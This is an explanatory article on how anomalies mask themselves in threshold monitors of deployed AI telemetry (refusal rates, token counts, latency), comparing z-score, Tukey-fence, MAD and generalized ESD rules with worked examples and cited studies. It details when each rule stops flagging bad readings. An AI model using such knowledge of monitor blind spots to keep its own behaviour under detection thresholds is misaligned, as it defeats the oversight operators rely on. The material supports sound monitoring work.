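# Masking of anomalies by inflated variance in the monitoring of deployed AI: z-scores, Tukey fences and median-based rules

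## How a monitor decides that a reading is abnormal

In statistics, masking occurs when a detection rule fails to flag anomalies because those anomalies, or others, have distorted the data that the rule treats as normal. Many rules measure how widely past readings vary and flag a new reading that falls far outside that range. If some past readings were anomalous, they widen the range, and a bad reading can then fall inside it. Rules that measure the range with a median instead of a mean are less affected, unless too many past readings are anomalous.

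The problem affects AI because the companies that run AI models currently monitor them with simple thresholds of this kind. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) argue that tests before release cannot replace monitoring afterwards, since a model can respond differently to the same input and real use differs from a controlled test. They also say that best practices and validated methods for such monitoring are at an early stage.

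### What the logs contain

Telemetry is the set of numbers that a deployed AI system logs about its own running and behaviour. Typical readings are:

- the refusal rate, which is the share of requests that a model declines to answer;
- tokens per answer, a token being a word or a piece of a word;
- the time to first token, or how long a user waits before an answer begins;
- the share of tool calls that end in an error, where the system is an agent (a model that works through a task in steps and calls tools such as a search engine);
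- retries per task, also for agents.

Some of these take little extra work to collect. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics*, a draft standard for logs of this sort, define metrics for token usage, the duration of each operation and the time to first token, and attach an error type to operations that fail. They define no metric for refusals, so an operator who wants a refusal rate must first sort the answers, for instance with a classifier. The conventions also group token counts into buckets, with each bound four times the previous one (1,024, 4,096, 16,384 and so on), so a median answer length taken from such a log is only a rough figure.

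*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a system for agents that records latency, output length, errors, tool success and retries at every step, and draws on a corpus of 2,823 agent runs. Recording a step took a median of 674 microseconds. The system also logged how improbable the model's own tokens were, which requires access to the model's probabilities. Removing those readings did not change the failure detector's accuracy in the four datasets that contained them, so an operator who rents a model through an API can log most of what such a detector needs.

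A monitor usually condenses many requests into one number per hour or per day. That number is the reading it judges.

### From a baseline to an alarm

A monitor works out what is normal from a set of past readings, called the baseline. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources, 57 of them from outside the academic literature, and divided the work of monitoring into stages. People first choose the metrics, the baseline and the thresholds. The system then collects readings, compares them with the baseline and sends an alert when one crosses a threshold, mostly without human involvement. After an alert, people look for the cause. Naveed and colleagues point out that the same metric can lead to different conclusions under different baselines and thresholds.

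For telemetry such as latency and errors, the 2026 review found that threshold checks predominate. That label covers thresholds calculated by any formula as well as those an engineer typed in by hand. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 136 studies, is more specific about the formulas. Its tables of techniques list the mean, the standard deviation, quantiles, the z-statistic, moving averages and cumulative sums. To check for changes in incoming data, only two studies used the z-statistic and six used plain summaries such as the mean and quantiles, while nineteen used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions and does not judge a single reading. Neither Tukey's fences nor the median absolute deviation appears in those tables by name. For latency, throughput and failed requests, the tables list what to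 measure but not how to tell a bad value from a good one.

Thresholds are common in AI monitoring, but nobody seems to have counted how many are based on a mean and a standard deviation. This practice is better documented outside AI. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes a 2013 article by Leys and colleagues, who reported that researchers still commonly looked for outliers beyond three standard deviations from the mean. They called the method problematic because outliers affect both the mean and the standard deviation.

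Popularity is also weak evidence that a method works. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated the monitor in live production. Fifteen sources criticised alert quality and thresholds because badly set thresholds produce so many alerts that engineers stop reacting to them. This pushes operators towards wider limits, which cause the monitor to miss more anomalies.

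### Three rules on one list

The z-score rule measures how many standard deviations a reading x lies from the mean m of the baseline:

z = (x − m) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, calculated by squaring each reading's distance from the mean, adding up the squares, dividing by n − 1 for n readings, and taking the square root. The rule flags x when z is above k or below −k, usually with k = 3. Lin, Zhang and Tong (2025), in *When Tukey meets Chauvenet*, call these three-sigma limits the best-known rule of their kind in industrial quality control.

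Tukey fences, which the statistician John Tukey introduced in 1977 along with the boxplot, use quartiles. A quarter of the readings lie below the first quartile Q1 and a quarter above the third quartile Q3. The distance between them is the interquartile range, IQR = Q3 − Q1, and the rule flags any reading outside

Q1 − 1.5 IQR to Q3 + 1.5 IQR

Some authors rescale the IQR to match the standard deviation of normally distributed (bell-curve) data. The fences here use the unscaled IQR.

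The MAD rule replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation:

MAD = 1.4826 × the median of |x − median|

The median-based rule, also called the Hampel identifier or modified z-score, flags readings more than 3 scaled MADs from the median, or 3.5 in some versions. The MAD (median absolute deviation) is the median distance of the readings from their median. In normal data, half of all readings lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, and multiplying it by 1 / 0.6745 = 1.4826 gives an estimate of one standard deviation.

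Take an invented agent whose tool calls failed at these rates, per thousand calls, on ten days (sorted here for convenience):

8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 40

The reading of 40 is obviously odd. The ten readings have a mean of 13.6 and a standard deviation of 9.4, so the 40 has a z-score of 26.4 / 9.4 = 2.81, and the z-score rule does not flag it. The quartiles are 10 and 12, which gives an IQR of 2 and an upper fence of 15. The median is 11 and the median distance from it is 1, so the MAD is 1.48 and the 40 lies 19.6 MADs from the median. The fences and the MAD rule both flag the 40 and no other reading.

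| Rule | Limits with the 40 in the baseline | Limits with the 40 held out |
|---|---|---|
| z-score, k = 3 | −14.6 to 41.8 | 5.9 to 15.4 |
| Tukey fences | 7 to 15 | 7 to 15 |
| MAD, 3 MADs | 6.6 to 15.4 | 6.6 to 15.4 |

The three rules give nearly the same threshold for an abnormal reading when the reading of 40 is excluded. Including it widens the z-score limits so much that the lower one is a negative failure rate, which is impossible, and the upper one is just above 40.

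### Whether a reading belongs to its own baseline

The baseline in the right-hand column consists of nine ordinary days and excludes the 40, which raises the z-score of the 40 from 2.81 to 18.6. Textbook presentations of outlier detection mostly include every reading in its own baseline, because they deal with cleaning a finished set of data. A live monitor can either include or exclude the reading it is testing.

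Suppose that n − 1 readings all have the same value and one reading lies a distance d above them. The mean rises by d / n, which leaves the odd reading d(n − 1) / n above the mean. The standard deviation works out at d / √n. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

z = (n − 1) / √n

and d has cancelled out. Scatter among the other readings only lowers the score. For ten readings the ceiling is 2.85, so a z-score rule with k = 3 can never flag anything in a baseline of ten that includes the reading under judgement. Raising the 40 in the list to 400 moves its score from 2.81 to 2.85. Eleven readings are the fewest with which a score of 3 is possible at all.

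Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give an example that reaches this ceiling. They take five measurements of a length, all close to 6.3, and misplace the decimal point in one so that it reads 63.1. The mean rises from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The wrong value has a z-score of 1.79, hardly more than the 1.41 of the most extreme reading in the clean data, so their cut-off of 2.5 does not flag it. The ceiling for five readings is 4 / √5 = 1.79, so no error, however large, could have scored higher. The MAD is 0.044 with or without the error, and the wrong value lies 1,277.5 MADs from the median.

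*Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (2016) describes the same upper limit on z-scores in a machine room, where several slow hard disks in a small group can mask one another from an administrator who relies on those scores.

A z-score has no fixed upper limit when the reading being tested is left out of the mean and standard deviation. *LatencyPrism* (2026), a tool that traces slowdowns in language-model serving, computes its z-score by subtracting the mean of a separate set of normal measurements from the mean of the suspect ones and dividing by the standard deviation of the normal set. The suspect measurements therefore cannot inflate the standard deviation used to judge them, but the score is reliable only if the normal set is free of anomalies.

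That condition fails easily. Suppose the agent's monitor holds out each new day's reading, flags the first 40, and then adds it to the baseline. If the next day's reading is also 40, the monitor compares it with the ten readings listed above, which give an upper limit of 41.8, and raises no alarm. A reading of 60 would still raise an alarm, with a score of 4.9, because the score of a held-out reading has no upper bound.

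### Masking, swamping and the breakdown point

Both failures on the list are cases of masking, in which the 40 hides itself or an earlier 40 hides it. The opposite error is swamping, in which a rule flags normal readings because anomalies have distorted the baseline. If the agent's ten baseline days had all fallen during an outage, with failure rates between 38 and 42, a return to a healthy 11 would set off the alarm. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022), a study of insurance data, defines both errors as effects that outliers have on the detection technique. They therefore differ from cases in which a rule works as designed but the anomaly is too small for it to detect.

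Statisticians measure an estimate's resistance to anomalous readings by its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of such readings in the baseline that can push the estimate arbitrarily far from its proper value. For the mean of n readings, this fraction is 1 / n, because moving one reading by d moves the mean by d / n, and d has no limit. One reading can also inflate the standard deviation without limit, since it is calculated from squared distances to the mean. A longer baseline dilutes a given anomaly, but a single large enough anomaly can still distort both estimates, which is why Rousseeuw and Hubert put their breakdown point at 0% for large n.

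Quartiles depend on rank, so raising a reading that is already above Q3 doesn't change Q3. Anomalies can move Q3 arbitrarily far only if they fill the top quarter of the ranking and reach Q3's own rank. The IQR therefore tolerates anomalies until they make up about 25% of the baseline. With ten readings, that takes three anomalies on the same side. The median is in the middle of the ranking and breaks down only when half the readings are anomalous. The same argument applies to the MAD, which is a median of distances, so its breakdown point is also 50%. No sensible estimate can do better, because once anomalies are the majority, the readings alone can't show which group is abnormal.

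Below its breakdown point, an estimate stays bounded but can still move. Lin and colleagues build a baseline of seven ordinary readings between −1.9 and 1.7 and two anomalies of 100. The anomalies push the standard deviation to 44.2, so their own z-scores are only 1.76. The comparison rule in the paper requires 1.92 and therefore flags nothing, while Tukey's upper fence lies at 5.6 and catches both. Lin and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that the limits of a quartile-based rule remain unchanged as long as outliers make up no more than a quarter of the data. In their own example, the two anomalies raise Q3 to the largest of the seven ordinary readings, which moves the fence outwards, though by a harmless amount. The contaminated share at which a rule stops flagging anomalies also depends on the rule's threshold, and differs from the breakdown point.

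### Spikes, drift and two kinds of baseline

A reading that jumps from 11 to 40 for one day and then returns to 11 is a spike. Drift is a lasting change in a reading's level or distribution, whether sudden or gradual. The monitoring literature often uses the word more narrowly. In the 2025 review, for example, Naveed and colleagues use "data drift" only for inputs that move away from the training data and "concept drift" only for a change in how inputs relate to predictions. Either can cause a lasting change in a logged reading, and so can a software update.

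None of the three rules uses the order of the readings, so shuffling the ten days would leave every limit unchanged. A monitor that applies these rules to data arriving over time can therefore account for time only through its choice of baseline.

A fixed baseline is chosen once by the operator and then left unchanged. Later anomalies cannot enter it, so they cannot mask one another. But a harmless lasting change, such as a new model version that writes longer answers, can set off the alarm every day until someone chooses a new baseline. Any fault already present when the operator chose the baseline also counts as normal.

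A moving baseline consists of the most recent readings and changes with every new one. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) describes a monitor for agent logs that converts each metric to a rolling z-score, using the mean and standard deviation over a fixed-length window. The rolling window is meant to account for drift in the metrics. This helps when the drift is benign, but it also adds every anomaly to the baseline as soon as it has happened. The formula does not specify whether the window includes the reading being judged. If it does, the score cannot reach 3 with a window of ten or fewer readings.

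### False alarms on clean data

Each rule flags a few readings even when nothing is wrong. In normally distributed data, the z-score rule with k = 3 has a false-alarm rate of about 0.27%, the share of readings more than three standard deviations from the mean. The MAD rule at 3 has the same rate in large samples, because the constant 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation; at 3.5 the rate falls to about 0.05%. Tukey fences are tighter. In normal data Q3 is 0.6745 standard deviations above the centre and the IQR is 1.349 standard deviations, so the upper fence is 0.6745 + 1.5 × 1.349 = 2.70 standard deviations above the centre. (Lin and colleagues print 2.62, apparently by mistake.) About 0.7% of normal readings fall outside the fences. In Lin and colleagues' simulation with 50,000 readings, the fences wrongly flagged 355 ordinary ones, close to the expected rate.

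An operator who watches fifty hourly readings makes 36,000 comparisons in a thirty-day month. If all the readings were normal, the z-score rule would raise about 97 false alarms and Tukey fences about 250. This difference in strictness also makes the rules harder to compare. When the fences catch a mild fault that the z-score rule misses, the reason may be entirely their tighter limit rather than their resistance to masking. Widening the fences from 1.5 to 1.72 IQRs makes the two rules equally strict on normal data.

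These rates apply to long baselines. When the baseline is ten clean readings including the one being judged, the z-score rule at 3 never raises a false alarm, because no reading among ten can score above 3. If the new reading is instead compared with ten other clean readings, the rule flags nearly 2% of normal readings, because a standard deviation from ten values is often too small by chance. With thirty, the rate is about 0.6%. Short baselines affect the MAD more. On normal data it needs roughly 2.7 times as many readings as the standard deviation to estimate the spread equally well, because it ignores how far out the extreme readings lie. Skewed readings, such as token counts and response times, raise the false-alarm rates of all three rules further.

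## A month of refusal rates with several bad days

The month in this example is constructed. A model refuses about 2.0% of requests on an ordinary day, and its thirty daily refusal rates, in per cent, are:

2.01, 1.94, 2.12, 1.98, 1.86, 2.05, 2.00, 1.90, 2.09, 1.96,
2.16, 1.79, 2.03, 1.92, 2.07, 2.21, 1.84, 2.08, 1.99, 1.93,
2.14, 2.02, 1.88, 2.06, 1.97, 2.10, 1.91, 2.00, 1.95, 2.04

The values have a mean of 2.00 and a standard deviation of 0.099, and they are spaced like a normal sample. Suppose a faulty safety filter raises the refusal rate to 6% on some days. These bad days replace the last values in the list. Their position makes no difference when the baseline is the whole month, but it matters a great deal when a lasting jump enters a moving baseline.

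The table gives each rule's upper limit, calculated from all thirty readings. A rule flags the bad days only when its limit is below 6.

| Bad days at 6% | z-score limit, k = 3 | Upper Tukey fence | MAD limit, 3 MADs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 4.34 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 2.33 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 6.07 | 2.36 | 2.39 |
| 7 | 8.10 | 2.62 | 2.55 |
| 8 | 8.47 | 12.06 | 2.62 |
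| 14 | 9.95 | 12.00 | 3.79 |
| 15 | 10.11 | 12.00 | 12.62 |

A single bad day has a z-score of 5.2, so the z-score rule flags it. With two bad days, each scores 3.7. With three, each scores 2.9 and the rule misses them all, although each is about forty standard deviations above the usual rate when the standard deviation is calculated from ordinary days. Leaving the new reading out of the mean and standard deviation doesn't help, because a rate of 6% on the thirty-first day would still be below the limit of 6.07%.

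Tukey fences flag the bad days when there are seven of them but miss them when there are eight, while the MAD rule still works with fourteen and fails at fifteen. With sixteen, the bad days are the majority and the median is 6%, so the MAD rule flags the healthy days instead, an error called swamping.

### Why the z-score rule fails at 10%

Suppose that a share p of the baseline lies a distance d above the rest, and ignore the small scatter within each group. The mean rises by pd, so each bad reading is (1 − p)d above the mean and each ordinary reading is pd below it. The average squared distance from the mean is

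p(1 − p)²d² + (1 − p)p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

and its square root is the standard deviation. Dividing (1 − p)d by it gives the score of every bad reading:

√((1 − p) / p)

The distance d cancels out, as it did for a single reading. The score equals 3 when 1 − p = 9p, which gives p = 10%. When p is 10% or more, the rule misses the whole group, however bad the readings are.

This calculation divides the squared distances by n. The z-score rule divides by n − 1, which makes the scores slightly smaller. For k bad readings among n, the ceiling becomes

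√((n − 1)(n − k) / (nk))

and *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* gives a proof. With k = 1 this is the earlier bound of (n − 1) / √n, which Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, credit to a 1988 article by Shiffler. For thirty readings the ceilings are 5.29 for one bad day, 3.68 for two and 2.95 for three. A 31-day month would raise the last figure to 3.005, but the ordinary scatter of the other days would still pull the actual score just below 3.

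The 10% limit holds for any set of readings, not only those that form two distinct groups. The readings' scores always average zero, and the squares of the scores average one (with the divisor n). Suppose that a share p of the readings all score at least t. For the average to be zero, the remaining readings must average −pt / (1 − p) or lower. The first group contributes at least pt² to the average square, and the others contribute at least p²t² / (1 − p). The sum of these minimums is pt² / (1 − p), which cannot exceed one, so t cannot exceed √((1 − p) / p).

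This is Cantelli's inequality, which is usually stated for a random quantity. The probability that the quantity lies t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1 / (1 + t²). A reading drawn at random from the baseline is such a quantity, so the inequality holds for any list of numbers, whatever their distribution. A z-score rule with threshold k therefore fails once bad days make up 20% of the baseline for k = 2, 13.8% for k = 2.5, 7.5% for k = 3.5 and 5.9% for k = 4. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms makes masking worse.

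If half of the bad readings are far above the rest and half are equally far below, their effects on the mean cancel. The ceiling on their z-scores is then 1 / √p, so the rule with k = 3 stops flagging them once they make up 11.1% of all readings, only a slightly higher share than when they are all on one side.

The inequality limits the score of the mildest reading in the group, but a more extreme one can still stand out. Suppose the three bad days have refusal rates of 6%, 6% and 12%. The 12% day scores 4.6 and raises an alarm, while the other two score 1.7. An operator who investigates only the flagged day would conclude that the fault lasted one day instead of three. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* states its ceiling for every reading, but the proof sets all the outliers to the same value. When their values differ, the largest can exceed the ceiling.

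The same paper rearranges its formula to find how many readings a z-score rule needs. With five outliers and a threshold of 4, the formula gives 86. The paper prints 55, but the highest possible z-score for five outliers among 55 readings is only 3.13. For a threshold of 3, the rule of thumb is ten readings per outlier, plus one.

The paper grew out of telemetry from more than 600,000 disk drives in groups of fourteen. The z-scores of disk usage within each group never exceeded 3.474. This limit is 13 / √14, the highest z-score possible in a group of fourteen, though the team that supplied the data had attributed it to physical constraints. Two equally slow disks in a group can score at most 2.36, and three at most 1.85. The groups could survive two disk failures but not a third, so an administrator relying on a threshold of 3 would have missed the most dangerous cases.

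### The 25% and 50% limits

Tukey fences fail when 25% of the readings are bad, which is the IQR's breakdown point. Once high bad readings fill the top quarter of the baseline, Q3 is a bad reading and the IQR is large. The upper fence, Q3 plus 1.5 times the IQR, is then far above the bad readings it should flag. In a month of thirty days, Q3 is the eighth-highest reading, so the fences fail at eight bad days (26.7%). If the bad readings were split equally between high and low, the fences would fail only when each side reached a quarter, so they could tolerate nearly 50% bad readings.

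The MAD rule likewise works until half the readings are bad, which is the MAD's breakdown point. With fifteen bad days out of thirty, the median is halfway between the highest healthy rate and 6%, at 4.08%. Every bad day is 1.92 points above it, and every healthy day is at least 1.92 points below. The median distance is therefore 1.92, and each bad day scores 1.92 / (1.4826 × 1.92) = 0.67.

Both limits assume that the bad readings are extremely far out. For milder ones, masking starts much earlier.

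### Milder bad days

Bad readings shift the quartiles even when they are too few for a quartile to fall among them. If 10% of the baseline consists of high, bad readings, the other 15% above Q3 is one sixth of the ordinary readings, so Q3 moves from their 75th percentile to their 83rd. Q1 moves from their 25th percentile to their 28th. If the ordinary readings are normally distributed, Q3 rises more than Q1 and the IQR grows.

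If a share p of the baseline is contaminated, the baseline's quartiles fall at the 0.25 / (1 − p) and 0.75 / (1 − p) quantiles of the ordinary readings, and its median falls at the 0.5 / (1 − p) quantile. The MAD is the distance from that median within which half of all readings lie. On normal data, 10% contamination increases the IQR by 15% and the MAD by 14%, while 20% contamination increases the IQR by 50% and the MAD by 38%.

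The next table converts this into upper limits, measured in ordinary standard deviations above the ordinary mean. The standard deviation of the whole baseline also depends on how far the bad readings are from the ordinary mean, so the z-score column is calculated with every bad reading exactly 4 ordinary standard deviations above it.

| Contaminated share | z-score limit, k = 3 | Upper Tukey fence | MAD limit, 3 MADs |
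|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 2.70 | 3.00 |
| 10% | 4.99 | 3.30 | 3.57 |
| 20% | 6.30 | 4.57 | 4.47 |
| 25% | 6.81 | always above the bad readings | 5.14 |
| 40% | 7.92 | always above the bad readings | 9.61 |

All three rules therefore miss a group of bad readings 4 standard deviations out when it makes up 20% of the data. In large samples, the z-score rule starts to miss the group at a share of about 4%, the MAD rule at about 15% and the fences at about 17%. The fences thus tolerate a slightly larger share than the MAD rule, although their breakdown point is 25% and the MAD rule's is 50%. The z-score rule's is 0%. When 40% of the readings are bad, which is still below the MAD's breakdown point, the MAD rule flags only readings more than 9.6 standard deviations out.

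The constructed month behaves the same way. Suppose the bad days have a refusal rate of 2.4% instead of 6%, so the model refuses a fifth more requests than usual. Each rule then flags all the bad days up to a certain number and misses them all if there is one more. That limit is one day for the z-score rule, three for the MAD rule and four for the fences.

The fences keep flagging bad days here after the MAD rule stops because they start from a tighter limit, but that limit also causes more false alarms in healthy months. In a table reproduced by Iglewicz and Hoaglin, Tukey fences flag at least one reading in 28.4% of clean, normally distributed samples of thirty.

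### Testing for one outlier, then for several

Statisticians met masking when they tried to test for outliers formally. *Sample Criteria for Testing Outlying Observations* (Grubbs, 1950) dealt with tests of whether the most extreme readings in a sample are too extreme to belong to it. What is now called Grubbs's test takes the reading furthest from the mean, divides its distance from the mean by the standard deviation, and compares the result with a critical value that depends on the sample size. For thirty readings and a 5% chance of a false alarm in the whole sample, the critical value is 2.91. Three bad days at 6% score 2.94, just above the critical value, but four score only 2.50, so the test misses them.

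*The problem of masking*, a page by the statistics software company GraphPad, shows the same effect in a small data set. One of the first eleven values is an obvious outlier, which scores 2.80 against a critical value of 2.35. Adding a second outlier lowers the largest score to 2.06, against a critical value of 2.41. With two equal outliers among twelve values, the largest possible score is 2.14, so the test cannot detect such a pair however far it lies from the other values.

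An analyst can remove a flagged reading and rerun the test, but this doesn't help when the first run flags nothing. The analyst can also choose the number of suspected outliers in advance and test them together, but this can cause swamping, where an outlier causes a normal reading to be flagged with it. Iglewicz and Hoaglin demonstrate this with eleven measurements of gear-tooth strength, in which the lowest value, 1,958, is an outlier and the next lowest, 2,185, is not. A test for two low outliers flags both, because 1,958 alone is extreme enough to push the test statistic for the pair past the critical value.

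The statistician Bernard Rosner's generalized ESD procedure (short for extreme studentized deviate) needs only an upper bound r on the number of outliers. It works as follows:

1. Find the reading furthest from the mean, divide its distance by the standard deviation, and call the result R₁.
2. Remove that reading, recalculate the mean and the standard deviation from the rest, and obtain R₂ in the same way. Continue until there are r such scores.
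3. Compare each score Rᵢ with its own critical value λᵢ.
4. Find the largest i for which Rᵢ exceeds λᵢ, and declare the first i removed readings outliers.

The critical values are

λᵢ = (n − i)t / √((n − i − 1 + t²)(n − i + 1))

Here t is the value that a Student t variable with n − i − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α / (2(n − i + 1)), and α is the accepted chance of a false alarm, usually 5%. The first critical value is the same as in Grubbs's test. The fourth step avoids much of the masking because a low early score does not end the search.

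NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, works through an example of Rosner's that tests 54 values for up to 10 outliers. The first score, 3.118, is below its critical value of 3.158, and the second is also below its own. The third score, 3.179, is the only one to exceed its critical value, which is 3.143, so the test identifies three outliers. Repeated use of Grubbs's test identifies none.

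For the constructed month with eight bad days at 6%, the procedure with r = 10 starts with a score of only 1.63. Each removal lowers the standard deviation. By the eighth step, one bad day remains among 22 healthy ones, and it scores 4.55 against a critical value of 2.78. The ninth and tenth scores are about 2, below their critical values, so the procedure declares exactly the eight bad days outliers. It also finds six bad days at 2.4%, which all three simple rules miss, with a sixth score of 2.91 against a critical value of 2.82.

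Although the procedure uses the mean and the standard deviation throughout, its advantage comes from recalculating them after each removal. Like the MAD rule, it still fails when half the days are bad. With fifteen bad days at 6%, the mean is midway between the two groups, and the procedure first removes the reading furthest from it, a healthy day's 1.79%.

*How to Detect and Handle Outliers* compares generalized ESD with fences in a simulation using samples of twenty normal values. To make the comparison fair, Iglewicz and Hoaglin widened the fences so that only 5% of clean samples had any value flagged. When they placed one outlier 4 standard deviations out, the fences detected it in 56% of samples and generalized ESD in 78%. With a second outlier at the same point, the detection rate fell to 39% for the fences but was still 77% for generalized ESD. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend generalized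 ESD for general use on normal data, and suggest choosing r on the high side because this adds few false alarms. They conclude that a value must be about five standard deviations out before such procedures flag it reliably.

### Davies and Gather's worst case

These tests don't define what counts as an outlier. Davies and Gather (1993), in *The identification of multiple outliers*, defined outliers by their position. They start from a model of the good readings, mark out a region where good readings almost never fall, and count every reading in that region as an outlier, whatever produced it. Another common definition is a reading produced by a different process from the good ones, but a faulty day can happen to have a normal refusal rate of 2.0%, and no rule could find it from that number alone.

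The size of the region depends on the sample size. Costa and Hennig (2026), in *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data*, who still build on this definition, give the formula

αₙ = 1 − (1 − β)^(1/n)

where αₙ is the probability that one good reading falls in the region and β is the probability that at least one of n good readings does. With β = 5% and thirty normal readings, αₙ is 0.17% and the region starts 3.14 standard deviations from the mean. In the constructed month, any refusal rate above 2.31% would count as an outlier. With a thousand readings, the boundary is at 4.05 standard deviations.

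An operator doesn't know the true mean or standard deviation, so a rule has to estimate the boundary from contaminated data. Davies and Gather compared two families of methods. One uses robust estimates such as the median and the MAD. The other, outward testing, starts with the least extreme suspects and works towards the most extreme, as Rosner's fourth step in effect does. Both families can reach the highest possible breakdown point, but in a more detailed analysis the robust methods performed better in the worst case. Davies and Gather also proposed a rule, based on a suggestion by the statistician Frank Hampel, that has the same form as the MAD rule, with a cut-off that depends on the sample size.

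One way to measure a rule's worst case is the greatest distance at which an outlier can go undetected. *The largest nonidentifiable outlier*, a later working paper on data with several variables, estimates such distances by simulation. This measure strongly favors the median. When 20% of readings are contaminated, the MAD rule finds every group of high readings more than 4.47 ordinary standard deviations out, while the z-score rule can miss a group however far out it lies.

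Robust rules have this guarantee because they ignore how extreme the most extreme readings are. Costa and Hennig make this point about a robust estimator that calculates its mean and spread only from the most tightly packed half or three quarters of the data. An outlier outside that subset cannot hide a milder one by being more extreme. But having more outliers still widens the estimated spread, because the subset must then include a larger share of the good readings.

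### Many outliers near the boundary

A guarantee about distant outliers doesn't cover those just past the boundary. Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius (2019), in *Multiple outlier detection tests for parametric models*, tested this case with 100,000 simulated samples per setting. They drew most readings from a normal distribution and placed the rest inside Davies and Gather's outlier region, at random distances past its boundary. A parameter θ set the average distance, in ordinary standard deviations. Each method had a nominal 5% chance of flagging anything in a clean sample.

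The table shows the average number of outliers that each method missed in samples of 1,000. Rosner's procedure had an upper bound of 400 outliers. The last row shows results for a new method by Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius.

| Method | 5 outliers, θ = 0.1 | 20 outliers, θ = 0.1 | 100 outliers, θ = 0.1 | 100 outliers, θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies–Gather rule, robust | 1.99 | 14.8 | 100 | 22.2 |
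| Rosner's generalized ESD | 2.12 | 12.7 | 55.8 | 4.43 |
| New method | 0.25 | 0.29 | 4.72 | 3.58 |

The robust rule missed all 100 outliers when they were close to the boundary. They contaminated 10% of the data, far below the breakdown point of 50%.

Most of this comes from the wider spread estimate. Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius use the median and a measure of spread called Qₙ for their robust estimates. Qₙ is based on the distances between all pairs of readings, and Rousseeuw and Hubert put its breakdown point at 50%, the same as the MAD's. When a tenth of the readings are outliers close to the boundary, Qₙ is about a fifth too large, which moves the estimated boundary from about 4.05 standard deviations to about 4.9. The simulated outliers lay at 4.15 on average, inside the new boundary. With θ = 4, most of the outliers were far beyond the new boundary, and the rule missed mainly those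 that fell between the old boundary and the new one.

When the outliers were very distant (θ = 1,000), the robust rule missed an average of 0.1 out of 100. These simulations are therefore consistent with Davies and Gather. The robust rule does well in the worst case, which concerns extreme outliers, and badly when there are many mild ones. The simulations also don't support a return to the mean and standard deviation. A version of the rule using those estimates missed almost three out of five outliers in samples of 100, even when the outliers were far away.

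Rosner's procedure can also suffer from masking, although ASTM's *Standard Practice for Application of Generalized Extreme Studentized Deviate (GESD) Technique*, an industrial standard, describes it as robust to masking. In the simulations, it missed more than half of the 100 outliers near the boundary. Its performance also depends heavily on the upper bound set for the number of outliers. With a bound of 5 and 20 true outliers, it missed at least 15, however distant they were, because it can never declare more than 5. Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius recommend setting the bound to 40% of the sample size.

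The new method does better because it considers how many readings are extreme as well as how far out they are, so it can detect a group of mild outliers even when none stands out on its own. It calculates robust scores, takes the five largest, and compares each with the score expected at its rank in a clean sample. In a thousand clean readings, the largest might well score 3.5, but the fifth-largest hardly ever would. If even the fifth is too large for its rank, the method declares the largest reading an outlier, removes it and repeats the comparison on the rest.

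Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius tested their own method on data with the distribution it assumes. It wrongly flagged up to 0.25 good readings per sample of 1,000, compared with 0.05 for the other two methods, and they advise against using it on samples of fifteen or fewer. Its advantage in finding outliers is also smaller in short samples. With ten outliers near the boundary among 100 readings, it missed an average of 2.21, while Rosner's procedure missed 6.88 and the robust rule 9.74. With eight outliers among fifty readings, which is closer to a month of daily readings, they missed 4.27, 5.70 and 7.90 respectively, so even the best method missed more than half.

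## Token counts, response times and rare events

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that ordinary readings follow a bell curve. A daily refusal rate can come close to one because it averages many requests, but readings from single requests usually don't. For example, most answers are short and a few are very long. With readings this skewed, a rule can raise thousands of false alarms or miss a bad reading even when its baseline contains no anomaly.

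### What published logs look like

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In each session, a developer makes one or more requests, and the agent handles each one in steps. A step is one call to the model plus any resulting tool calls.

| Reading | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
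|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per step, Claude Code | 690 | 252 | 1,671 | 6,571 |
| Output tokens per step, Codex | 415 | 184 | 939 | 3,508 |
| Time for one model call | 13.2 s | 5.7 s | 22.2 s | 1.4 min |
| Time for one tool call | 18.4 s | 0.3 s | 13.6 s | 3.6 min |
| Response time per request | 4.3 min | 38.3 s | 6.4 min | 43.9 min |
| Estimated cost per session | $9.70 | $0.61 | $13.40 | $178 |

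The mean tool call time is above the 90th percentile. Calls longer than a minute account for 4% of tool calls but 85% of total tool time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the same pattern among Claude Code users in general. The median turn, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasts about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile is about sixty times as long.

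The exact shape of these distributions differs between published traces. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's cloud service and found that an exponential distribution fits the output lengths of most ordinary language models well. Reasoning models' outputs were longer and varied more in length. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) modelled output lengths from another platform with a lognormal distribution in *FineServe*, and found heavier tails in large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. In *BurstGPT*, by Wang, Kang and colleagues (2024), the distribution of ChatGPT's response lengths has two peaks.

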